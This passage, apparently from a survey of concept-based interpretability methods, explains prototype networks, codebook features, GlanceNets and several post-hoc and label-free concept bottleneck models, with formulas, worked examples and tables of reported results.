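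The first of three training stages adjusts the backbone and the prototypes while the final layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a species and its own prototypes and −0.5 between it and all others. Two extra loss terms shape the concepts. A cluster loss pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and a separation loss pushes the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species.

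The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch representation from the training photographs of its species. Users can then look at a real patch for each prototype instead of reading a concept name. Chen and colleagues proved that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it can't change predictions that were correct by a wide enough margin. The third stage adjusts only the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "it isn't a cardinal, so it may be a jay".

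With six backbones, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the plain network's to 2.9 points above it. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect. These results used photographs cropped with the dataset's bounding boxes, so the method had some human help in finding the bird. On uncropped photographs, three individual networks had accuracies of 72.7% to 75.7%.

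### Codebook features

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) adapted the idea to language models by restricting the outputs of some parts of the network. Each restricted part has a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. The model picks the *k* codes with the highest cosine similarity to the part's activations and passes on their sum instead of the activations.

If the two codes are (3, 4) and (5, 0) and the activations are (4, 3), their cosine similarities with the activations are 0.96 and 0.8, so with *k* = 1 the next part of the network receives (3, 4). It would receive the same vector if the activations were (8, 6). A code is either on or off, which makes it easier to study than a neuron whose weak activations may also carry information.

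Tamkin and colleagues start from a trained model and fine-tune it with the codebooks in place, using its original loss plus a reconstruction loss that keeps the chosen codes close to the activations. Codebook features are therefore close to a post-hoc method, but the finished model does compute with its codes. Performance was much worse when the team used only the reconstruction loss and kept the language model's own weights fixed.

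The first test used sequences of two-digit numbers in which each of 100 numbers could lead to 10 others. The layers had only 128 neurons, but the model learned separate codes for the numbers and for particular digits within them. These codes identified the current number with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping in the codes for a different number made the model continue as if it had been given that number. However, only 63.7% of the steps this model generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original. Allowing 128 active codes instead of one raised this to 95.8%, but then no single code represents the model's state.

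Codebooks also reduced accuracy on ordinary text. A 410-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly without codebooks and 46.7% with them. A 160-million-parameter model without codebooks did as well as the larger model with them. The codebooks covered only the larger model's attention heads, which pass information between words, so much of its computation didn't go through codes.

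The codes affected what the models wrote. When the researchers switched on hand-picked codes for football, the share of generated texts that mentioned it rose from 7.5% to 95%. Some codes were less intuitive. For example, one that seemed to represent fighting was active on "the" but not on "quarrel" right beside it. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note that the evidence comes from fairly small models and few tasks, so nobody knows how well the approach scales.

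### Similar to the network, similar to a person

All three designs compute with their concepts, but that doesn't make the concepts understandable to people. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) argue in *GlanceNets* that the substitutes for labels don't ensure this either. Sparse or mutually independent concepts may still be meaningless, and a prototype can respond to things unrelated to the patch that illustrates it. Many different sets of concepts fit the same data, so no unlabelled method can guarantee that it finds the ones people use.

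*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. The team tried to produce pairs that are similar only to the network and pairs that are similar only to a person.

For the first test, they added noise too faint for people to see, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The noise was meant to move a prototype's best match, for example from a bird's head to its stomach, without changing the predicted species. They tried this on the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. The best match moved for at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs with one backbone and 93.0% with another. Training on noisy images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy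 on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

Such noise does not arise by accident, and similar tricks fool ordinary networks too. The second test is more worrying because its conditions could arise in practice, for example if the data came from two sources. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 species as heavily compressed JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. The networks learned to use the compression as a clue. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% on the originals. The explanations still showed heads and wings, with no sign that compression mattered. Compressing random training images removed most of the problem, but a developer would first have to suspect that compression was the cause.

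*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested such explanations on ordinary users in 19 studies, each with 50 online workers. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four candidate classes, with the class names hidden, and had to pick the correct class. The results below are for birds. The first column of figures covers wrong predictions, and the second covers photographs that the model classified correctly.

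| Method | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (post-hoc heatmap) | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (built-in heatmap) | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes in a decision tree) | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet's explanations gave participants some information, since they scored above the 25% expected from guessing in the second task. But participants believed more than half of its wrong predictions, and a post-hoc heatmap helped them more than ProtoPNet's explanations did when choosing between classes. Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its match, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's own similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06.

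The study's participants weren't bird experts, and the researchers simplified the explanations after pilot studies, leaving out most of ProtoPNet's technical details. ProtoTree's version of the second task also differed, because participants had to make the tree's last two decisions themselves. Despite these limits, the results are a fair warning about how non-experts read prototypes.

### Later prototype networks

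Much of the later work is meant to make prototypes fewer or clearer. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on such models. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, which reduces duplicates. PIP-Net is designed to learn prototypes that match human intuition, and can give no answer when it finds no confident match. ProtoConcepts illustrates each prototype with several patches, so a user can look for what they have in common. LucidPPN adds information about colour, but shape and texture remain mixed together.

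These changes reduce the guesswork, but a person still has to infer what the patches share. Elhadri and colleagues list the quality and number of prototypes as the main open problem. On medical images, the models often learn many irrelevant prototypes and have trouble locating the region that matters.

Newer user studies have more encouraging results, but their questions are easier. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) introduces a method for keeping prototypes from duplicating each other. Most bird photographs activated only three prototypes, and 50 people rated the method's explanations above ProtoPNet's for the variety of parts, the sufficiency of the evidence and the lack of clutter. These ratings don't measure whether people can spot wrong predictions, which participants in HIVE found difficult. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), final-year medical students preferred prototypes from a model that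 had first learned without labels, even though its predictions were slightly less accurate. This may be because the more accurate model's prototypes helped to separate diagnoses but weren't typical of them.

### What a few labels buy

The framework of Sarkar and colleagues trains a concept module beside an ordinary classifier. It can do this with concept labels, without them, or with a substitute task in which the network must use its concepts to predict whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The table shows the accuracy of predictions made from the concepts alone and how far the concepts were from people's attribute labels.

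| Model | Animals, accuracy | Birds, accuracy | Animals, distance | Birds, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | 76.4% | 58.8% | 0.99 | 1.34 |
| Sarkar, no labels | 79.3% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Sarkar, rotation task | 79.8% | 61.8% | – | – |
| Sarkar, concept labels | 83.3% | 62.6% | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 81.6% | 64.2% | 0.91 | 1.17 |

Full labels raised accuracy by four points on animals and about one on birds, and rotation added less than a point. The distances are hard to interpret for the unlabelled models because nothing in their training assigns a particular unit to a particular attribute. On ImageNet, which had no concept labels, the prediction from the concepts differed from the reported prediction for about 10% of pictures, so the concepts explained a different answer from the one reported.

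GlanceNets, introduced by Marconato and colleagues, can learn when only some of the examples have concept labels. An encoder splits its output into named concepts and unnamed factors. The decoder uses both to rebuild the picture, but the classifier receives only the named concepts. The model can therefore store details such as the background in the unnamed factors without using them in the prediction.

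Marconato and colleagues judged concepts by alignment, meaning that each concept depends on only one property of the picture and rises or falls steadily with that property. They compared GlanceNets with ordinary bottlenecks on two sets of simple artificial pictures and one of celebrity faces, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training examples. GlanceNets' concepts were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons, and their accuracy was about the same in 14.

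Labels for 1% of the artificial pictures were enough for both kinds of model to reach very high alignment. On faces, both did poorly at 1% and improved with more labels, even though the researchers had kept only the 10 attributes that ordinary bottlenecks could learn well. But 1% of the training data was about 5,900 pictures in one of the artificial sets and only about 1,000 faces. The artificial sets also contain nearly every combination of properties, which makes the properties easier to tell apart.

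Better alignment didn't stop leakage. The team repeated the odd-or-even test, this time training the concepts only on fours and fives and then using other digits. On a scale where 0% means guessing and 100% means perfect accuracy, an ordinary bottleneck leaked 28% and a GlanceNet without its safety check leaked about 30%. The safety check, which rejects inputs that look unlike the training data, reduced leakage to about 2%. But it did so by rejecting about 85% of the test digits, which the researchers then scored as random guesses. The check is useful for unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't remove extra information from the concept scores of familiar ones.

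*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) says that GlanceNets need a moderate but not trivial number of annotations. It also argues that concepts must match the vocabulary of the person who will use them. Concepts learned from a radiologist's labels could therefore be well aligned for other radiologists but mean little to a patient.

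## Converting a trained network into a concept model

Conversion turns a trained network into a concept model without retraining most of it. It keeps the backbone, which turns an image into activations, and replaces the rest with a concept layer and a simple classifier. Converted models resemble post-hoc methods in that the concepts are added after the main training, and ante-hoc methods in that every prediction uses the concepts.

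### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced this procedure:

1. Freeze the backbone, so that its weights no longer change, and drop the original output layer.
2. Find a concept activation vector *v*ᵢ for each concept, as in TCAV. The team used 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without it, which needn't come from the task's own data.
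3. Score each picture for each concept by projecting its activations *a* onto the vector: *c*ᵢ = (*a* · *v*ᵢ)/‖*v*ᵢ‖².
4. Train a linear layer to predict the answer from the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
5. If the concepts miss too much, train a residual predictor on the full activations and add its output to that of the concept part.

The striped picture from the earlier TCAV example scores 7.4 for "striped", and the converted model computes a new class score from that number.

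Steps 3 and 4 involve only weighted sums, so they collapse into one. For vectors of length 1,

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*a* · *v*ᵢ) = *a* · (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)

The converted model is therefore a linear classifier on the activations, except that its weights for each class must be a weighted sum of the concept vectors. With 8 concepts and 500 neurons, it can use at most 8 dimensions of the 500-dimensional activation space. The residual predictor is a second linear classifier without this restriction. It trains while the concept part stays fixed, so it learns to correct the concept part's mistakes.

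| Task | Original | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| COCO-Stuff (everyday objects) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The first three rows give accuracy, and the COCO-Stuff row gives mean average precision. The skin-lesion rows give the probability that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues count both skin tasks as successes for a model with only eight concepts. That is fair for HAM10000, but on ISIC the model performed considerably worse when it used the concepts alone. The large loss on CIFAR-100 is probably because its 170 general visual concepts capture few of the fine differences between classes.

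For some tasks, the team replaced the example pictures with phrases. CLIP, a vision-language model, maps images and text into the same space, so the text vector for "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. With phrases and longer concept lists, the concepts-only accuracy rose to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100.

Conversion also needs far fewer labels. An ordinary bottleneck on the same frozen bird backbone reached 62.9% accuracy, slightly above the original network, but it used all 112 attribute labels for every training photograph. To match the converted model's accuracy, it needed about 20 times as many labels.

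The residual makes the explanation harder to trust. On the two CIFAR datasets, it mostly changed predictions that the concept part was unsure about, and the changes corrected mistakes. But its design doesn't limit it to such corrections, since it could do the whole task alone. Adding the residual also leaves the displayed concept weights unchanged, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts' net effect may differ. Suppose "striped" has a weight of 2 and the residual includes −2 times the striped vector. Moving the activations along that vector then has no effect on the class score, but the explanation still shows a weight of 2.

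### Accuracy with meaningless concepts

High accuracy after conversion is weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random vectors.

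This can happen even with far fewer random directions than neurons. If a layer has 500 neurons but its activations occupy only a 50-dimensional flat subspace, 50 random directions are enough to reconstruct the activations exactly. The output layer can then recover whatever the original classifier computed. Real activations lie only approximately in such a subspace, but the experiments also suggest that far fewer directions than neurons are enough.

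The team also checked the concept vectors directly, on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes. They trained one set of vectors on pictures that showed the same concepts in a very different style, such as abstract patterns. These vectors recognised the concepts with 98% accuracy in pictures in that style but 77% in the shape pictures. The converted model still classified essentially every shape correctly, because its output layer had adapted to the faulty concept scores. When the team replaced this layer with one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%. With vectors trained on the shape pictures, accuracy stayed at 100% after the same replacement.

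Ramaswamy and colleagues found that TCAV's explanations depend on where the example pictures come from. Conversion has the same problem, and retraining the output layer hides it. Anyone who takes concept pictures from another dataset should therefore label at least a few of the task's own pictures and test the concept scores on them.

### Editing the whole model

A user of a converted model can correct a concept for one picture, or delete a concept's weight, which changes every later prediction. For example, if all the training pictures of tables also contain a dog, the model may give "dog" a large weight for the class "table". The user can set that weight to zero without any new data.

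Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this in ten such cases, where the misleading object was absent from the test pictures. Deleting the weight raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Also enlarging the remaining weights to compensate raised it to 75.0%, a total gain of 9.3 points (before rounding) and nearly half the gain from retraining on the test conditions. With the residual, the same edit gained only 5.8 points, presumably because the residual still carried information about the misleading object.

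In a user study, 30 machine-learning practitioners saw the ten concepts with the largest weights and chose which to delete, without knowing what was wrong with the training data. They took about 34 seconds per model, and their deletions raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly.

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the work. They broadly confirmed that conversion preserves accuracy and works without labelled concept datasets, but they couldn't reproduce the benefits of editing. In their controlled test, editing hardly changed accuracy from 86.4%. In their user study, participants' deletions lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly more than random deletions did.

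Midavaine and colleagues' unedited models in the controlled test were about 20 points more accurate than the original team's, which suggests that the two teams didn't test quite the same thing. Midavaine and colleagues also report missing code and details. Still, the contradiction is serious enough that nobody should assume deleting a suspicious concept will help. They also extended the method to sound. On one set of city noises, the converted model reached 55.8% accuracy without the residual and 60.3% with it, compared with 61.3% for the original network. On a more varied set, the best converted model reached 41%, compared with 67% for the original network.

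### Starting from what the backbone has learned

A list of concepts written beforehand may include some that the backbone can't detect. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) instead finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. Its method, DN-CBM, trains an SAE on CLIP's image activations and uses the SAE's coefficients as concept scores.

CLIP also automates the naming. The method computes text vectors for 20,000 common English words and names each SAE direction after the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. The SAE and its names then stay fixed, and only a sparse linear layer is trained for each task.

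| Model, with CLIP's ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Scenes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the activations | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| DN-CBM | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |

The names depend heavily on the vocabulary. Two directions, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, were both named "bridges". Adding those phrases to the vocabulary gave them separate names, whereas removing "bridge" changed their names to "prague" and "lisbon". In a user study, directions whose vectors were far from any word's vector also tended to show no consistent concept. Byrman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that many active directions didn't match their names. Their improved naming method gave more interpretable concepts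 but slightly lower accuracy.

Editing worked better for Rao and colleagues than in the reproduction study. They trained a model on land birds photographed on land and water birds photographed on water, then tested it on all four combinations. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for water birds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Each class used only five concepts, so few could still carry information about the background.

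*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from the backbone's activations, but uses a multimodal language model to name and score them. It then approximates each image's activations as a sum of a few selected concepts. The output layer receives this approximation instead of the concept scores.

### Relabelling the discovered concepts

De Santis and colleagues use an SAE to find concepts but don't use its coefficients in the final model. They argue that a name is only a hypothesis about what an SAE direction does, and that such hypotheses are hard to verify. If the coefficient named "hooked beak" also rises for curved branches, a bottleneck built from it will also use the branches and label them "hooked beak".

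Their Mechanistic CBM therefore uses the SAE's directions as candidate concepts. For each direction, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate the direction strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Five of the non-activating images are chosen to look similar to the activating ones, which helps GPT-4.1 distinguish fine differences. GPT-4.1 then proposes a name, which can't be a class name, and the method merges concepts whose names mean nearly the same thing.

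Next, for each concept, GPT-4.1 labels whether it appears in each of up to 1,000 images. About half are chosen from images that activate the SAE direction, because a random sample would contain few examples of a rare concept. A new concept layer learns only from the labelled image–concept pairs, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

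The table compares models at an NCC of 5, which means five concepts on average account for 95% of the contributions to a class score.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, labelled without regard to class | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP backbone | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
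| DN-CBM, CLIP's ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 35.4% | 46.7% |

DN-CBM's accuracy evidently depends on combining many concepts. With CLIP's ResNet-50, its ImageNet accuracy was 72.9% in Rao and colleagues' test but 46.7% here. The comparison is somewhat unfair because DN-CBM works only with CLIP, while the Mechanistic CBM used backbones trained on each task. The Mechanistic CBM still lost 6.6 points on skin lesions, so short explanations reduce accuracy even when the concepts come from the network itself.

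The new concept layer was also better at predicting its own labels. On bird images, it ranked an image with a concept above one without it about 90% of the time, compared with 62% for VLG-CBM. But each model had its own concepts and its own automatic labels, which can be wrong, so the result shows that the concepts were learnable but not that they were correct.

Relabelling makes the concept scores match their names better but reflect the original network less faithfully. A DN-CBM score measures how strongly a direction that the SAE found in the backbone is present for an image. A Mechanistic CBM score is a prediction of how GPT-4.1 would label the image, which may differ from what the backbone represents.

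### Keeping only the useful concepts

An SAE can supply thousands of concepts, far more than a person can check. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects a small set for each task by comparing a growing concept model with a "teacher", usually a small black-box classifier trained on the same backbone.

In each round, the method measures which part of the teacher's output the selected concepts fail to explain. It takes the images with the largest errors and finds regions that matter to the teacher but not to the concept model. Concepts that are active in those regions become candidates. Each candidate *j* gets the score

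*s*ⱼ = ‖*c*ⱼᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*c*ⱼ‖

where *c*ⱼ lists the concept's activations across all images and *R* contains the unexplained part of the teacher's output. If *R* is (2, 0, 1) for three images, a concept with activations (2, 0, 1) scores 5/√5 = 2.24. A concept that is equally active everywhere, (1, 1, 1), scores 3/√3 = 1.73, and one active only on the middle image scores 0. The method adds the best candidate, retrains the concept model and repeats until it comes close to the teacher's accuracy or stops improving.

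Each step of final training uses only the first k concepts selected, with k chosen at random. The finished model can therefore stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

Across six image datasets, the models used 145 concepts on average and were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. Choosing concepts at random required 231 and left a gap of 2.1 points. Skin lesions were the hardest case, where the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy. The method also works on text, where it sorted news articles by topic with 90.4% accuracy using about 94 concepts. A linear classifier that used more than 31,000 SAE directions had the same accuracy.

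Because naming comes last, it is practical for an AI agent to test each proposed name by editing images and observing how the concept responds. This is more careful than choosing the nearest word, but AnyBottle still uses the SAE's own activations, and nobody has yet verified these names systematically, so De Santis and colleagues' objection still applies. Stammer and colleagues point out that the selection favours agreement with the teacher rather than correctness. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the concept model will tend to copy it, although a person is more likely to spot it among 100 concepts than among 10,000.

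### What a converted model explains

Researchers disagree about which of these models are post-hoc. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) describes concept bottlenecks in general as interpretable by design, but marks Yuksekgonul and colleagues' version as post-hoc and VLG-CBM as not. Schmalwasser and colleagues count both as post-hoc because both keep a frozen backbone. The disagreement is easier to settle by asking which network's predictions someone wants to explain.

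A converted model without a residual is ante-hoc with respect to its own predictions, because it computes every answer from its concept scores. It is called "post-hoc" only because the concept layer is added after the original network is trained. A model with a residual is only partly ante-hoc, because its answers also depend on the residual, which bypasses the concepts.

A converted model explains the original network's predictions only to the extent that the two models agree. On CIFAR-100, the original classifier was right 70.1% of the time and the concepts-only model 52.0%, so they must have disagreed on at least 18% of the pictures. Models with equal accuracy can also disagree. If two models are both 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different pictures, they can disagree on up to 20% of them.

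The output layers in these methods learn from the correct answers rather than the original network's answers, so any agreement with that network is a by-product. AnyBottle uses its teacher to select concepts, but its final training also uses the correct answers. In one test on medical abstracts, the teacher was barely better than guessing and the concept model beat it by 16 points. That is good for accuracy, but the concept model doesn't explain the teacher's mistakes. Tapli and colleagues' distillation would be better for explaining the teacher because it trains a bottleneck to imitate another classifier's scores.

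Two models may reach the same answer in different ways, as in Rudin's example of predicting rearrest from different factors. Sharing a backbone reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the original output layer may use directions that no concept covers. Several of the experiments also had no original classifier to explain. For example, CLIP had no output layer for CIFAR-100 until the researchers trained one as a baseline.

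The converted model's explanations describe the system in use when that model replaces the old network. If the owner keeps the old network running and shows users the converted model's explanations, the owner should at least measure how often the two give the same answer.

### Intervening without replacing the network

Some owners of trained networks want to correct concepts without replacing the network. Koh and colleagues thought post-hoc analysis couldn't offer this, because even a good probe doesn't show how to edit the activations so that only one concept changes. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do it with a small set of concept-labelled examples.

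They first train a probe *q* to predict the concepts from a layer's activations *z*. When a user supplies corrected concept values *c*′, an optimiser looks for new activations *z*′ that minimise

λ*L*(*q*(*z*′), *c*′) + *d*(*z*, *z*′)

The first term is small when the probe's output on the new activations is close to the user's values. The second is the distance from the original activations, and λ balances the two. The rest of the network then computes a new answer from *z*′. Because *c*′ covers all the labelled concepts, the user can change one and try to keep the others fixed.

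In the TCAV example, a plain picture has activations (3, 0) and scores 2.4 along the striped vector (0.8, 0.6). The smallest edit that raises its score to 7.4 moves the activations 5 units along the vector, to (3, 0) + (4, 3) = (7, 3), which happens to match one of the striped pictures. With a nonlinear probe, the optimiser has to search for the smallest edit step by step.

The benefit of correcting a concept depends on whether the later layers use the information the probe detects. Laguna and colleagues measure this benefit as intervenability, the average fall in prediction loss after a correction. If correcting the concepts lowers the average loss from 0.7 to 0.4, intervenability is 0.3. They can also increase it by fine-tuning the later layers to give the right answer from the edited activations. In the simplest version, the earlier layers stay fixed, so the probe remains valid.

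Fine-tuning made interventions considerably more effective, and on chest x-rays the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. A doctor could therefore mark a finding the network missed and get an updated diagnosis.

Without fine-tuning, this method is post-hoc and supervised, and its answers come from the original network. Fine-tuning produces a new network, but this is not an ante-hoc concept model because its predictions still depend on all the activations. Laguna and colleagues show that a model can respond well to concept corrections without a concept bottleneck.

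## Where concept labels come from and how they fail

Calling a method supervised or unsupervised doesn't specify who or what supplied the concept labels. A photograph needs only one class label but a separate judgement for every concept. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists the need for human concept labels among the main difficulties with bottleneck models. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by reusing another dataset's labels, labelling only part of the data, or having other models produce the labels.

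### What each source costs

| Who or what labels | What the user supplies | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, on the task's own data | A judgement for every concept in every training picture | About 3.7 million judgements for the bird photographs |
| People, on a separate dataset | Some example pictures for each concept | 50 pictures with each concept and 50 without, for a post-hoc concept bottleneck model |
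| People, on part of the task's data | Judgements for a fraction of the pictures | 1% of the training pictures in the cheapest GlanceNet tests |
| Other models, on the task's own data | Class names and computing time | A few minutes to 20 hours on one graphics processor for Label-free CBM |

Using a separate dataset for concept examples takes much less work than labelling the task's own training pictures. Labelling 170 concepts in CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures would take 8.5 million judgements, while 100 example pictures per concept need only 17,000. Earlier teams have already labelled Broden's pictures, so using them requires no new judgements. The same examples can also be reused for other tasks. However, pictures from a separate dataset may look different from the task's own, and the choice of dataset can change the explanation.

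When only some pictures have concept labels, the concept loss applies only to those pictures, while the other losses apply to every picture. The GlanceNet results suggest that the number of labels this saves depends on how hard the concepts are to learn.

Labels from other models, called surrogate labels, are now the most common choice. In Knab and colleagues' list, none of the ten bottleneck models from 2020 to 2022 used a language model or vision-language model to detect concepts, but about 60% of those from 2025 did.

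### Label-free CBM

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a bottleneck on any trained backbone in four steps:

1. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, lists the most important features of each class, the things people often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. A program deletes phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or nearly identical to another phrase, as well as those that CLIP hardly detects in the training pictures.
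2. CLIP scores every training picture for every remaining concept. The score is the dot product of the picture's vector and the phrase's vector.
3. A linear concept layer learns to reproduce CLIP's scores from the backbone's activations. The backbone stays frozen.
4. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

Step 3 doesn't require the concept layer to match CLIP's numbers exactly. For each concept, the method takes CLIP's scores across all the pictures, *p*, and the layer's own scores, *q*, and rescales each list to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then maximises the cosine similarity of their cubes:

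sim = (*q*³ · *p*³) / (‖*q*³‖ ‖*p*³‖)

Cubing turns a score of 2 into 8 and a score of 0.5 into 0.125, so the pictures with the most extreme scores count most. The method drops any concept whose similarity on separate validation pictures is below 0.45.

For ImageNet, this left 4,505 concepts to score against more than a million training pictures, which makes over 4.5 billion pairs. A person judging one pair per second without a break would need more than 140 years.

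| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Original with a sparse output layer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

Oikarinen and colleagues also compare their 74.3% on birds with 59.6% for a post-hoc concept bottleneck that used the experts' concepts. But the original network behind that 59.6% seems to have been much weaker, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported 61.2% for their original network. Most of the difference is therefore probably due to the network rather than the concepts.

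The quality of the concept list also had little effect on accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model was 86.6% accurate without any of the filters and 86.3% accurate with all of them. The filters help the reader, for example by preventing the concept "cat" from being used to explain the class "cat".

Individual surrogate scores can be wrong, and a user can correct them as in any bottleneck. The ImageNet model classified a picture of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because its score for "a hat" was 2.70. Setting that score to zero gave the right answer.

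### LaBo and VLG-CBM

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, start from a much larger pool of concepts. For their model, LaBo, GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class. A smaller language model splits the sentences into short phrases, and a program removes the class names. The method then chooses a set of phrases *C* for each class, 50 by default, from the class's candidates *S* by maximising

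α Σ *D*(*c*) + β Σ max φ(*s*, *c*)

The first sum covers the chosen phrases *c*. *D*(*c*) is high when CLIP associates a phrase with only a few classes. If CLIP's average scores for a phrase split 90 to 10 between two classes, *D* = 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33, but an even split gives −0.69. The second sum totals the similarity, φ, between each candidate *s* and the chosen phrase closest to it. This sum keeps the 50 phrases from all describing the beak.

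LaBo uses CLIP's score for a phrase as the concept score and trains only the weights between concepts and classes. A weight starts higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class, which helps most when training pictures are scarce. With one training picture per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's activations. With all the training data, LaBo averaged 85.7%, compared with 87.4% for the linear classifier.

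LaBo's concepts did less well when people checked them. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten pictures that CLIP ranked highest for a concept and asked which ones the concept described. The annotators chose 14% on average. When the ten pictures instead came from the class that the concept was supposed to describe, they chose 24%. Blurry pictures in the CIFAR datasets explain part of these low scores, but the scores still fit poorly with the paper's description of the concepts as largely factual. Choosing phrases at random instead of with the formula raised the 14% to 23%, which the team attributes to the formula's preference for specific phrases that are harder for CLIP to match.

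Some of LaBo's concepts aren't visible, but CLIP still gives every photograph a score for them. One of the top three concepts for the Arctic tern was that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, and one for the tiger lily was a scientific name.

VLG-CBM, by Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), labels concepts with an object detector instead of CLIP's scores. A language model again lists the concepts. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any phrase, then searches each training picture for them and draws a box around each match, with a confidence between 0 and 1. A concept counts as present if at least one of its boxes exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, "hooked beak" would count as present if its boxes scored 0.2 and 0.6. The concept layer trains on these yes-or-no labels, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class. A person can also check the labels, because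 the boxes show where the detector found each concept, which a CLIP score doesn't.

One can also ask a vision-language model whether the concept is in the picture and use the probability it gives to "yes" as the label, as Schmalwasser and colleagues describe.

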